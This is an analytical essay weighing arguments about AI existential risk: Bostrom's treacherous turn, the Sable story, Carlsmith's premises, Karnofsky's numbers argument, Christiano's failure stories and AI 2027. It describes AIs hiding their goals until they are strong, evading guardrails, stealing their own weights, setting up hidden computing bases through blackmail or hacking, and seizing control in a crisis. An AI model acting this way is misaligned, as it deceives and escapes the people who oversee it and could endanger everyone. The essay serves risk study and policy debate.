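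An AI may start planning a betrayal only after it becomes more intelligent. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to be helpful and earn money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides this idea until nobody can stop it. An AI might even accept its own destruction by deliberately malfunctioning in a way that gave its engineers false confidence in the next system, if it expected that system to have the same goal.

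The early part of this scenario requires only human abilities. To cooperate strategically, the AI must recognise that its makers are watching it and predict how they will react. Job applicants do this, and MIRI remarks that even fairly unintelligent people can behave well until they get a chance to seize power. A human-level AI could probably do the same in conversation, though it might not be able to disguise its internal workings from researchers inspecting them. It could also do AI research about as well as its makers, and might escape the sandbox by hacking or persuasion, as a skilled criminal might.

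*Superintelligence 8*, a later part of the reading guide, lists six "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization in that field, so a single human-level system has none of them, even if it hacks as well as the best human hacker.

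How easily an AI could pass from the first level to the second depends on speed. Grace's discussion includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano commented there in 2014 that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that without rapid change there was little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubted that more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power.

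The treacherous turn argument is stronger as a claim about evidence than as a prediction of what AI will do. Suppose engineers think an AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned AI always passes their test. If a misaligned AI would lie poorly and pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to 17%. If it would lie well and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 49%. So engineers can learn less from good behaviour as AI becomes better at deception. But this gives them no reason to raise their original estimate. With the same 95% pass rate, someone who started at 5% would still be at about 5% after a pass.

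### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters of their book on a fictional takeover. A company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model, Sable (SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Among other differences from the strongest models of 2025, Sable reasons in raw numerical vectors instead of ordinary language (AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), so its overseers cannot simply read its thoughts. The table follows Kraus's outline of the plot and adds the ability each step would require.

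| What Sable does | Ability it needs | Would one human-level AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gets around its safety guardrails | Spotting and evading its overseers' checks | Probably, if the checks are weak |
| Steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and runs an unmonitored copy | Hacking, and access to enough computers | Yes, if security is poor |
| Gains access to biology laboratories | Money, persuasion or hacking | Probably, with human helpers |
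| Starts a pandemic | Expert biology and a way to get laboratory work done | Possibly |
| Improves itself into a superintelligence | AI research beyond anything its makers have achieved | Not alone, though many fast copies might |
| Invents microscopic self-replicating factories | Science far beyond present human knowledge | No |
| Covers the Earth with power plants and sends out space probes | Control of industry, with no effective opposition | No, unless it already had those factories |

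Sable does most of its early damage before it becomes a superintelligence. If the story ended with the pandemic, it would describe a global catastrophe from which survivors might recover. The later steps, which require superhuman ability, make the loss permanent. The scenario therefore fits the view that extinction would require a superintelligence, but it does not suggest that weaker AI would be safe.

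Early in the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, and as far as anyone knows, no AI has tried to take over the world since. This means an AI can be brilliant at mathematics without the other things that make Sable dangerous. It doesn't refute the story, because Sable also has hidden goals, long-range plans and an opportunity to escape.

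Kraus points out that people could stop Sable at each obstacle it overcomes. AI companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI models could monitor Sable's messages for signs of malice. In an online supplement, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that protecting the whole world against even the foreseeable attacks would be the hardest thing humanity had ever done, and would almost surely fail. They add that a superintelligence would find a route nobody had thought of. This is a reasonable answer for a superintelligence, but Sable isn't one yet when it steals its weights. Ordinary security could still defeat it at that point, which is a reason to improve security even if it would be useless later.

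*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* also describes the scenario as deliberately slow and comprehensible. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have skipped straight to superintelligence. Showing that one route is blocked would not show that they all are, although a long list of possible routes does not establish that any of them would work.

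### Why there might be only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could not learn from failure with superintelligence, as they usually do, because the first serious failure would kill them. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to the book, divides AI development into two periods. In the first, AI cannot kill everyone or resist correction, so researchers can test it safely. In the second, it can do both, so researchers cannot run a test that is both realistic and safe. They must therefore align AI in the first period with methods that will work in the second.

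Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing a weak AI to testing a would-be dictator. Before putting a co-worker called Bob in charge of the country, people might let him play dictator of a small town to see whether he abuses his power. Bob may behave well because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job. With an army behind him, he would face a different choice. A weak AI may likewise refrain from trying to take over only because it would fail.

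Good behaviour in weaker AI systems is an uncertain guide to how a superintelligence would behave. A superintelligence would have options that its weaker predecessors never considered, and it might build successors whose minds worked differently. Today's usual training method rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and MIRI argues that this fails when people cannot understand the AI's plans well enough to judge them.

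Space probes are Yudkowsky's favourite example of how engineering fails when nobody can go back and fix a mistake. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes NASA's Viking 1 lander, which could receive software updates from Earth. In 1982 an update meant to help its failing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and engineers never regained contact. The Mars Observer probe disappeared in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a fuel leak during eleven months in space, which tests on Earth had not reproduced. NASA understood the physics of those probes far better than anyone understands the internal workings of a large AI model.

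Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts a failed probe, which NASA could replace in a few years for hundreds of millions of dollars, with a failure to control superintelligence, which could kill everyone on Earth.

The examples show that tests can miss something important, but not how often this would happen with AI. In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online debate about the book, one participant observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions in the two places differ, but not in ways that affect how the machine works. It is hard to argue that gaining the power to take over the world would make so little difference, because it would give a misaligned AI a reason to act that it never had before. Even so, how well test results would carry over is a matter of degree, and neither side has measured it.

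### Whether AI would improve suddenly

Collier thinks the one-chance argument depends on a "fast takeoff", which Yudkowsky and Soares mention in two sentences of their book's introduction but never defend. In a fast takeoff, AI would leap from well below human ability to far above it, leaving researchers little time to study anything in between. AI progress was fast in the few years before the book came out, but it followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, and Collier replies that it has already spent plenty of time between the two. If progress remains continuous, people should get more than one chance to find out which safety methods work.

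Yudkowsky denies that the argument needs a sudden jump in AI capability. In his essay on irretrievability, he notes that the Mars Observer travelled to Mars continuously and was still lost. In 1940 the German army entered France one battalion after another, but the French had no time to rebuild their defences between battalions. He argues that even if AI improves gradually, at some point it would become able to kill everyone, and whatever methods people were relying on would then have to work.

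In the same debate, the alignment researcher Boaz Barak gives a more specific reason for optimism. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and with more responsibility. If the models were becoming deceptive, he argues, they would make mistakes, and people would see failures of growing size long before one that killed everybody. For all of the models to appear perfectly helpful, they would have to hide their intentions flawlessly while still making errors at everything else. Barak does not rule out disaster, but thinks it would come after humanity had "many shots and missed them all".

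Others replied that researchers might fix every failure they could see and still miss one that appeared only once takeover was possible. MIRI similarly warns that the first AIs to attempt deception will be bad at it, and that people may wrongly conclude that deception is no threat.

Yudkowsky seems right that gradual progress does not remove the final untested step. But Collier and Barak are right that it would make the step smaller and give people more evidence before they took it. Without a fast takeoff, the one-chance argument is still a reason for serious worry, but it no longer supports near-certainty. That would also require showing that the lessons from slightly weaker systems were almost sure to fail.

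### Kraus's three unsettled questions

Kraus argues that the case for near-certain extinction leaves three questions open. One is how hard alignment will be. Near-future AI might be clever enough to help researchers solve the problem and still be safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI able to solve it would be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell which of its solutions were correct. Both sides were guessing about systems that nobody had yet tested. But the case for near-certain extinction requires such help to be very unlikely to work, so Kraus needs to show only a modest chance that it would.

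Kraus also questions whether a misaligned superintelligence would win, because by the time one existed, there might be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which could help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. Yudkowsky adds in the irretrievability essay that several superintelligences could negotiate a deal among themselves that left people out. The number of AIs therefore matters less than whether at least some powerful ones are aligned, so this question depends heavily on the previous one.

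The risk also depends on what happens before superintelligence arrives. In the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful AI regulations, and nobody suspects that an AI caused the pandemic. Kraus finds this implausible in a world where AI has already taken jobs, run scams and perhaps assisted terrorists. Public alarm might lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". That is sometimes true, but as Kraus says, showing that it is generally true would take another book. Their own proposal also depends on governments responding effectively before it is too late.

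Kraus still sees reason for concern, since even a small chance of extinction may be too high. Many other critics take a similar position. Collier worries about superintelligence and reports that most AI safety researchers do too, but that they are much less convinced that one AI would suddenly become able to defeat everyone. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes most people in AI safety, including Alexander, as "uncertain and confused", and credits MIRI with unusual "moral clarity". Clarity makes MIRI's message easier to understand but is not evidence for the 90% figure.

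### A halt before superintelligence

MIRI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere until researchers know how to align it, which it thinks could take several generations. As a first step, it wants governments to build an "off switch", a system for tracking the specialised chips that advanced AI requires, confining them to monitored sites, and shutting projects down if necessary.

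Four MIRI researchers worked out the details in a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would measure each training run by the number of arithmetic operations it used:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
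| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the limit would have ruled it out. People could still use existing AI, but nobody could keep a cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these would let developers build more capable AI with the same number of operations.

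The treaty would stop development before AI reached human level in AI research. Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence most, but they think AI able to automate AI research could produce superintelligence within months or a few years. MIRI adds that nobody can predict exactly where the point of no return is. So even people who believe that only superintelligence could cause extinction may have reason to stop development well before AI reaches that level.

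Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction, rather than MIRI's 90%, would be enough to justify a halt, since governments already impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are far less likely and far less deadly. The case for a halt also depends on the belief that milder measures would not work. If lessons from weaker systems carried over reliably to stronger ones, as Barak expects, developers could proceed in stages and test each one. If aligned AIs could hold a misaligned one in check, governments could invest in defence.

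It also matters whether anyone could control a superintelligence. MIRI expects one to kill its developers along with everyone else, so it rejects the plan of having a responsible government build it first. That plan might make sense if the main danger were that criminals or hostile states would misuse an obedient AI. On this view, a halt in one country would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

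Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful technology, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it did not exist. They welcome support from people who might want a halt because of unemployment, war or misuse. But those dangers alone would not justify calling a worldwide halt the only acceptable option, because humanity could probably survive them and could try less drastic remedies first.

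## The view that human-level AI would be enough

Many researchers who fear misaligned AI think that a large number of AI systems, each about as capable as a skilled person, could take over even if none of them were superintelligent. If they are right, a halt that allowed human-level AI but nothing beyond it would come too late.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the most detailed version of the argument. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems with three properties:

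- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** their model of the world is broad enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

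AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person can what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

Carlsmith says that a system could have all three properties without being a superintelligence or even AGI. Several smaller systems working together would also count. He deliberately set the bar low, and warns that some systems above it might not be very threatening. This makes the capability premise easier to accept, but it also makes it less certain that such systems would defeat humanity.

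Carlsmith focuses on AI systems that seek power, as instrumental convergence suggests many would. He thinks people could more easily stop a harmful AI that didn't seek power, because its existing power would limit the damage it could do.

The table gives his six premises. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
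| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI may progress more slowly than forecasters expect |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build them | 80% | Specialised tools might do the same work |
| Difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
| Damage: some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures would probably come first and prompt precautions |
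| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain it |
| Catastrophe: this loss destroys humanity's potential | 95% | A future under AI control might still be good |

The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

From his six premises, Carlsmith estimates about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit all six. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

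Changing one or two premises at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility rises to 100% | 7.9% |
| Feasibility and incentives both rise to 100% | 9.9% |
| Difficulty rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Disempowerment rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Disempowerment falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |

Even if such AI were certain to become feasible, the estimate would rise only to about 8%. Most of the remaining doubt is about how hard the systems are to make safe and whether they could overcome everyone who opposed them. Someone who believes that only a superintelligence could defeat humanity would give disempowerment a much lower probability and get a total nearer 1%.

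In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gave no new figures for the separate premises, but the total would reach 10% if the first five probabilities each rose by about a seventh of their value, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%. Because such small changes can double the result, neither figure deserves much weight as a precise forecast.

### Whether multiplying premises misleads

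Some readers objected to Carlsmith's method. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of his paper, one commenter pointed out that a 5% risk means about 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. The commenter suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and ends up with an overall probability that is too low.

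Carlsmith had already named three ways this could happen. First, people may hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If someone never gives a premise more than 90%, the conclusion of a six-premise argument can get at most 53%, and splitting the same argument into twelve premises lowers that limit to 28%. Second, people may underestimate how closely the premises are connected. Suppose AI alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and two steps towards catastrophe each have a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step has a 50% chance on its own, so multiplying them gives 25%. The true figure is 41%, because if one step happens, alignment is probably hard and the other step becomes more likely. Third, the catastrophe might happen even if a premise is false. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive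 to do so.

To check for these errors, Carlsmith restated the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also replied in the discussion that takeovers that break one of his premises probably make up no more than half of the total risk. If so, including them would at most double his estimate.

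Breaking an argument into steps can also correct an estimate that is too high. A forecaster in the same discussion said that people tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic happening, and that asking them about each step usually lowers their estimate. A single premise can contain several steps. For nearly all of humanity to lose power permanently, the AIs might have to avoid early detection, cooperate, overcome any AIs on the human side and prevent a later recovery. Four steps at 80% each give 41%, close to Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment, while four steps at 50% each give 6%.

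Estimates made without a chain of premises offer a comparison, though they are not obviously better. Paul Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Some of the difference from Carlsmith's original 5% is because Carlsmith's estimate only ran to 2070, while Christiano's had no deadline.

The objection is a good reason to treat Carlsmith's 5% as uncertain, and perhaps somewhat low. But accepting it would not bring his estimate up to that of MIRI's research leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90%. However closely his six premises are connected, the probability that all of them are true cannot exceed the 65% he gives the first, feasibility by 2070. He could not reach 90% without raising that figure.

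### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

AIs no smarter than people would need some other advantage to disempower humanity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that this advantage could be their numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just trained a human-level AI already has enough computers to run an enormous number of copies.

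Karnofsky's calculation adapts estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It assumes that around 2036 a company trains one AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and running a copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second:

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years

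The computing power that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then increase their number by earning money to rent more computers and by finding ways to run on less computing power.

A more recent estimate does not depend on Cotra's assumptions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects that the computers used to train a very powerful model could also run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this on the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027. Since "millions" is vague, the table uses one million and five million as examples.

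| Instances | Speed compared with a human | Equivalent number of human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 times | 10 million |
| 1 million | 100 times | 100 million |
| 5 million | 10 times | 50 million |
| 5 million | 100 times | 500 million |

This calculation assumes that every instance works as well as a skilled person, that the company uses the whole cluster to run copies, and that an AI working ten times as fast does the work of ten people. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a fast AI still has to wait for experiments, deliveries and slower people. Karnofsky's 300 million is within the range, but the lowest figure is a thirtieth of that, or 0.2% of the working-age population. These estimates suggest that the AI workforce in 2027 could be as large as a country's, but would not yet rival humanity's. More companies and more computers would raise the total.

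Much smaller groups already exist. Kokotajlo (2026) says in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that the "Swarm" that attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had about a thousand members. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to run swarms hundreds of times larger if they automate their research.

Large numbers alone would not give AIs power, since workers outnumber managers in most companies and people could switch off the computers that the AIs run on. Karnofsky replies that the AIs would first try to set up a safe "headquarters". They could get people to rent buildings and servers for them through payment, persuasion or blackmail, or exploit security holes so that a company's computers appeared to be doing ordinary work. If armies had already put AIs in charge of drones, the AIs might be able to defend territory openly. From this base they could make money, recruit more allies and develop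 weapons, perhaps including biological ones.

Human criminals and rebels have done most of these things, which supports Karnofsky's claim that such acts do not require superintelligence. But no criminal or rebel group has ever defeated the whole world, so his argument also depends on the number of AIs. Limiting that number would help only as long as none escaped. Karnofsky warns that if plenty of computers were available to rent, one escaped AI could copy itself, earn money and rent computers for more copies.

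### Whether the AIs would act together

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and that they cooperate, so his argument is only about whether they could win. He gives little detail on how they would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could do something as simple as emailing each other.

Copies of one AI have an obvious reason to cooperate if they all want the same change in the world. But each copy might instead want a high score on its own task, or to keep itself running. The copies would then have the same kind of goal but conflicting interests.

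A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret. If a thousand copies each had an independent one in a thousand chance of giving the plot away, the plot would have a 37% chance of staying secret. The chances for real copies would not be independent, since whatever led one to keep quiet would probably lead the others to do the same. Their similarity would also help investigators, who could test one copy with thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave and learn about the rest.

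Carlsmith thinks copies of an AI may share information and coordinate much better than human groups do, and that even AIs with fairly different goals might join forces against people. Karnofsky compares AIs to the population before a revolution, when most people avoid hopeless attacks on the government but many may join in quickly once they see a real chance of success. If AIs behaved the same way, a long period of calm would be weak evidence of loyalty, as with Bostrom's treacherous turn.

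Other AIs might defend humanity against misaligned ones, as Kraus suggested about superintelligence. Karnofsky answers that the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans, but this assumes that nearly all powerful AIs are misaligned. If half of them stayed loyal, humans would have as many of these AIs working for them as against them.

Carlsmith gives some reasons for hope. He expects many specialised tools that do not plan or seek power, and some of these could help people monitor the systems that do. Serious accidents might also lead governments to act, as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. His main worry is what he calls an "alignment tax", which would put careful defenders at a disadvantage against reckless rivals if safe AI costs more or performs worse than unsafe AI. Companies that use similar training methods may also produce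 AIs with similar faults, so having many developers does not guarantee that their AIs will have different goals.

The argument from numbers makes it plausible that AI could be very powerful without being much smarter than people. But to defeat humans, a large share of the AIs would still have to want much the same thing, and that depends more on how developers train them than on how many copies they run. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil also disagree about how well AIs would treat humans they far outnumbered, and about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice.

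### Christiano's two ways to fail

AIs might never need to seize control if people willingly hand it over. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways this could happen, as an alternative to the familiar story in which one powerful AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

In the first story, AI gives people what they can measure instead of what they want. Trial and error is good at improving anything with a quick, clear score. A police force can use it to reduce the number of reported crimes, but it is much harder to score whether people are safer. As AI becomes better at raising such scores, the police might hide their failures and discourage complaints. Companies might raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and advisers might mislead investors about what their money achieves.

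At first, people notice some of these problems and choose better measures or ban the worst abuses, but over time the system becomes too complicated for them to correct. Many citizens sense that something has gone wrong, but they are also getting richer, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that humanity has lost control.

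The story begins with AI well below human level, since a program can lower the number of recorded complaints without understanding policing. The ending requires more capable AI, because human reasoning has to become too weak to compete with the manipulation that AI has learned. Many specialised systems might achieve this together without any of them being superintelligent, but their combined ability to persuade and deceive would have to exceed that of the people trying to restore control.

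In Christiano's second story, some AIs actively seek influence. Training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence has a reason to score well, because good performance leads people to trust it, so training might favour it as much as an honest one. Christiano thinks this could easily happen by default. He also finds it reassuring that training changes systems gradually, since a helpful pattern of behaviour might become established before any AI was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

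In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a bang", the influence-seekers make themselves useful for years and take on more work in companies, government and the armed forces. There are occasional scandals, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts society so badly that people could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. At that point the AIs gain more by grabbing control than by behaving well. As some of them stop cooperating, the disruption spreads and others follow. In a quieter version, generals give an order and find that the automated army ignores it.

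Much of this second story requires only human-level ability. Employees can hide their ambitions until they are promoted, and an organisation can depend on staff who are no cleverer than its leaders. The AIs don't need to plan the final crisis together, because the same emergency gives them all a reason to act. But Christiano's story also requires the AIs to outthink whatever is supposed to detect them, and to be sophisticated enough that people can't get rid of them afterwards. Human-level AIs might meet the first condition if the detectors were poor. They would struggle to meet the second unless people had become so dependent on AI that they could not run farms, power stations or armies without it.

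### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells a much more detailed story with two endings. The leading American company keeps racing against China in one and slows down in the other. The table follows the race ending, as co-author Eli Lifland retells it in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP.

| Period | What happens | Level of AI involved |
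|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | AI becomes good at coding and makes AI software progress about 1.5 times as fast | Below human level overall |
| Early 2027 | AI has almost automated coding, and China steals the leading model from "OpenBrain", a fictional American company | About human level in programming |
| Rest of 2027 | AIs take over AI research, develop their own goals and appear to sabotage safety research | Human level, rising to superintelligence |
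| 2028 | Robots build more robots, and the US and China agree to share control of a merged AI without realising that both their AIs are misaligned | Superintelligence |
| 2030 | The AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon | Superintelligence |

In 2027, an employee resigns and leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials holds the crucial vote on whether to slow down. In the race ending, they decide not to. The AIs then do all the research on their successors, and give those successors their own goals instead of the ones people intended.

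At that point the AIs need the skills of good human researchers, the trust of their employer and the ability to hide what they are doing. Human-level AI is therefore enough for OpenBrain to lose control of its research. But if AI progress stopped in the middle of 2027, OpenBrain would have a large staff of dishonest AI researchers and would still need people to build its chips and run its power stations. The AIs wait until 2030 to kill anyone because they first want to be sure they can survive without human help, which they achieve through superintelligence and a vast robot industry. *AI 2027* thus shows how human-level AI might produce a hostile superintelligence, rather than how it could defeat humanity without one.

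The slower ending is only a little more comforting. OpenBrain switches to a safer way of developing AI and ends up with an aligned system, but has just a few months to test it. Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took much longer, but struggled to make it seem realistic.

Lifland does not expect every detail to come true. For example, the AIs in the story pursue things that are useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves, and the team thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of this being right. A story this detailed is almost sure to be wrong somewhere, but the detail is useful because it lets readers see exactly which step they doubt.

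### How the authors changed their dates

The team considered the year in the title the most likely one for AGI to arrive, which is different from the year by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving. The table shows when two of the authors put that even chance, using figures from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They count an AI as AGI only if it can match or beat the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work, a much higher standard than matching one skilled person.

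| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

During 2025 the team moved its forecasts to later dates. It then began moving them earlier again, mainly because AI got better at programming faster than the team had expected. In August 2026 AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in the story. The story's political predictions had been less accurate, as China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a single national effort. The forecasts from August onwards assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so they do not allow for governments slowing it down.

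The largest change came in November. After the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the story. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. The term means an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

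Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that AI could automate AI research without soon matching top experts in everything else. Progress in other fields might depend on data that AI companies cannot quickly collect. The Lifland team gave a 35–65% chance that AI would at least match top experts in nearly all cognitive work by the end of 2027, but Tadepalli considers that outcome unlikely. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

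The pace of progress also affects which kind of takeover is more plausible. Christiano's 2019 stories take place in a world that has had time to put AI to work almost everywhere. He noted that if progress were fast enough, the failure would look more like the familiar story of a sudden takeover, and would happen inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano thought AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and that he called for a pause. AIs that took over so soon would have had little time to become indispensable to armies and governments, so they would have to rely more on superior ability. If Tadepalli is right about the delays, human-level AI could instead spend years spreading through the economy, which would give people more time both to become dependent on it and to notice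 what was going wrong.

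## The view that weaker or obedient AI could suffice

Some researchers think scenarios about superintelligent or human-level AI assume too much. An AI far too weak to defeat humanity could still make a nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, or leave people less able to cope with one. A powerful AI that obeys every order could also be as dangerous as a disobedient one, if the person giving the orders wants to kill millions of people or rule everyone.

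### Pathways through other risks

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen traced such effects to how AI in 2022 was already shifting power between states, companies and citizens and changing the information people received.

They tentatively consider rivalry between states the most important of these pathways, because it affects five of the six sources of risk they examine. If the United States and China each fear that the other will dominate through AI, they may neglect shared problems, skip safety precautions and build autonomous weapons. AI may also make hacking easier. A state that could read its rival's secrets while protecting its own might be more tempted to launch a nuclear first strike, and the resulting nuclear winter could cause worldwide famine.

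Companies can use their power to resist regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make Facebook and Google pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Governments are also gaining power over citizens. Both democracies and dictatorships have adopted AI surveillance, such as automatic face recognition, faster than experts expected. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fear that this could help a repressive regime last indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody died.

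Their information pathway can be traced from social media to a pandemic:

1. Social media companies use AI to choose what each user sees, and design it to hold people's attention so that they view more advertisements.
2. Posts that provoke anger hold attention well, so the AI shows them to more people, whether or not they are true.
3. During the Covid-19 pandemic, false claims about the disease and the vaccines spread on these sites.
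4. People who believe such claims, or who stop trusting the authorities, are less likely to isolate, wear masks or get vaccinated.
5. In a pandemic with a much deadlier virus, perhaps an engineered one, their refusal lets the disease spread out of control.
6. So many people die that humanity never recovers.

Researchers had documented the early steps by 2022, although it is hard to tell how much misinformation would have spread without AI. The later steps are much less certain. People might react differently to a virus that killed half of those it infected, and fear alone might keep many at home. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen rely on earlier research for the claim that a pandemic could end humanity's prospects.

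Whether the AI in this example is misaligned depends on whose wishes count. It delivers the attention the company asked for, but many users would reject what it gives them.

Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much such pathways could matter. He puts total existential risk at 1 in 6 and the risk from misaligned AI at 1 in 10, which leaves about 1 in 15 for everything else. If AI made those other risks 50% more likely, it would add about 3 percentage points, a third of his figure for misaligned AI. If it made them 10% more likely, it would add less than one point. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no estimates. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, such as helping people plan and coordinate their response to a disaster, so they show how AI could raise the risk, but not that it does so overall.

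The race between states could also end with one of them building an unsafe AGI, but that pathway still depends on the capability premise.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the "decisive" risk of a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until a further shock, which it might otherwise have survived, causes a permanent collapse.

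Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040:

1. Fake videos and personalised propaganda leave people unable to agree on basic facts.
2. Criminals take over internet-connected household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. AI also makes bioterrorism easier.
3. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and many people stop criticising them.
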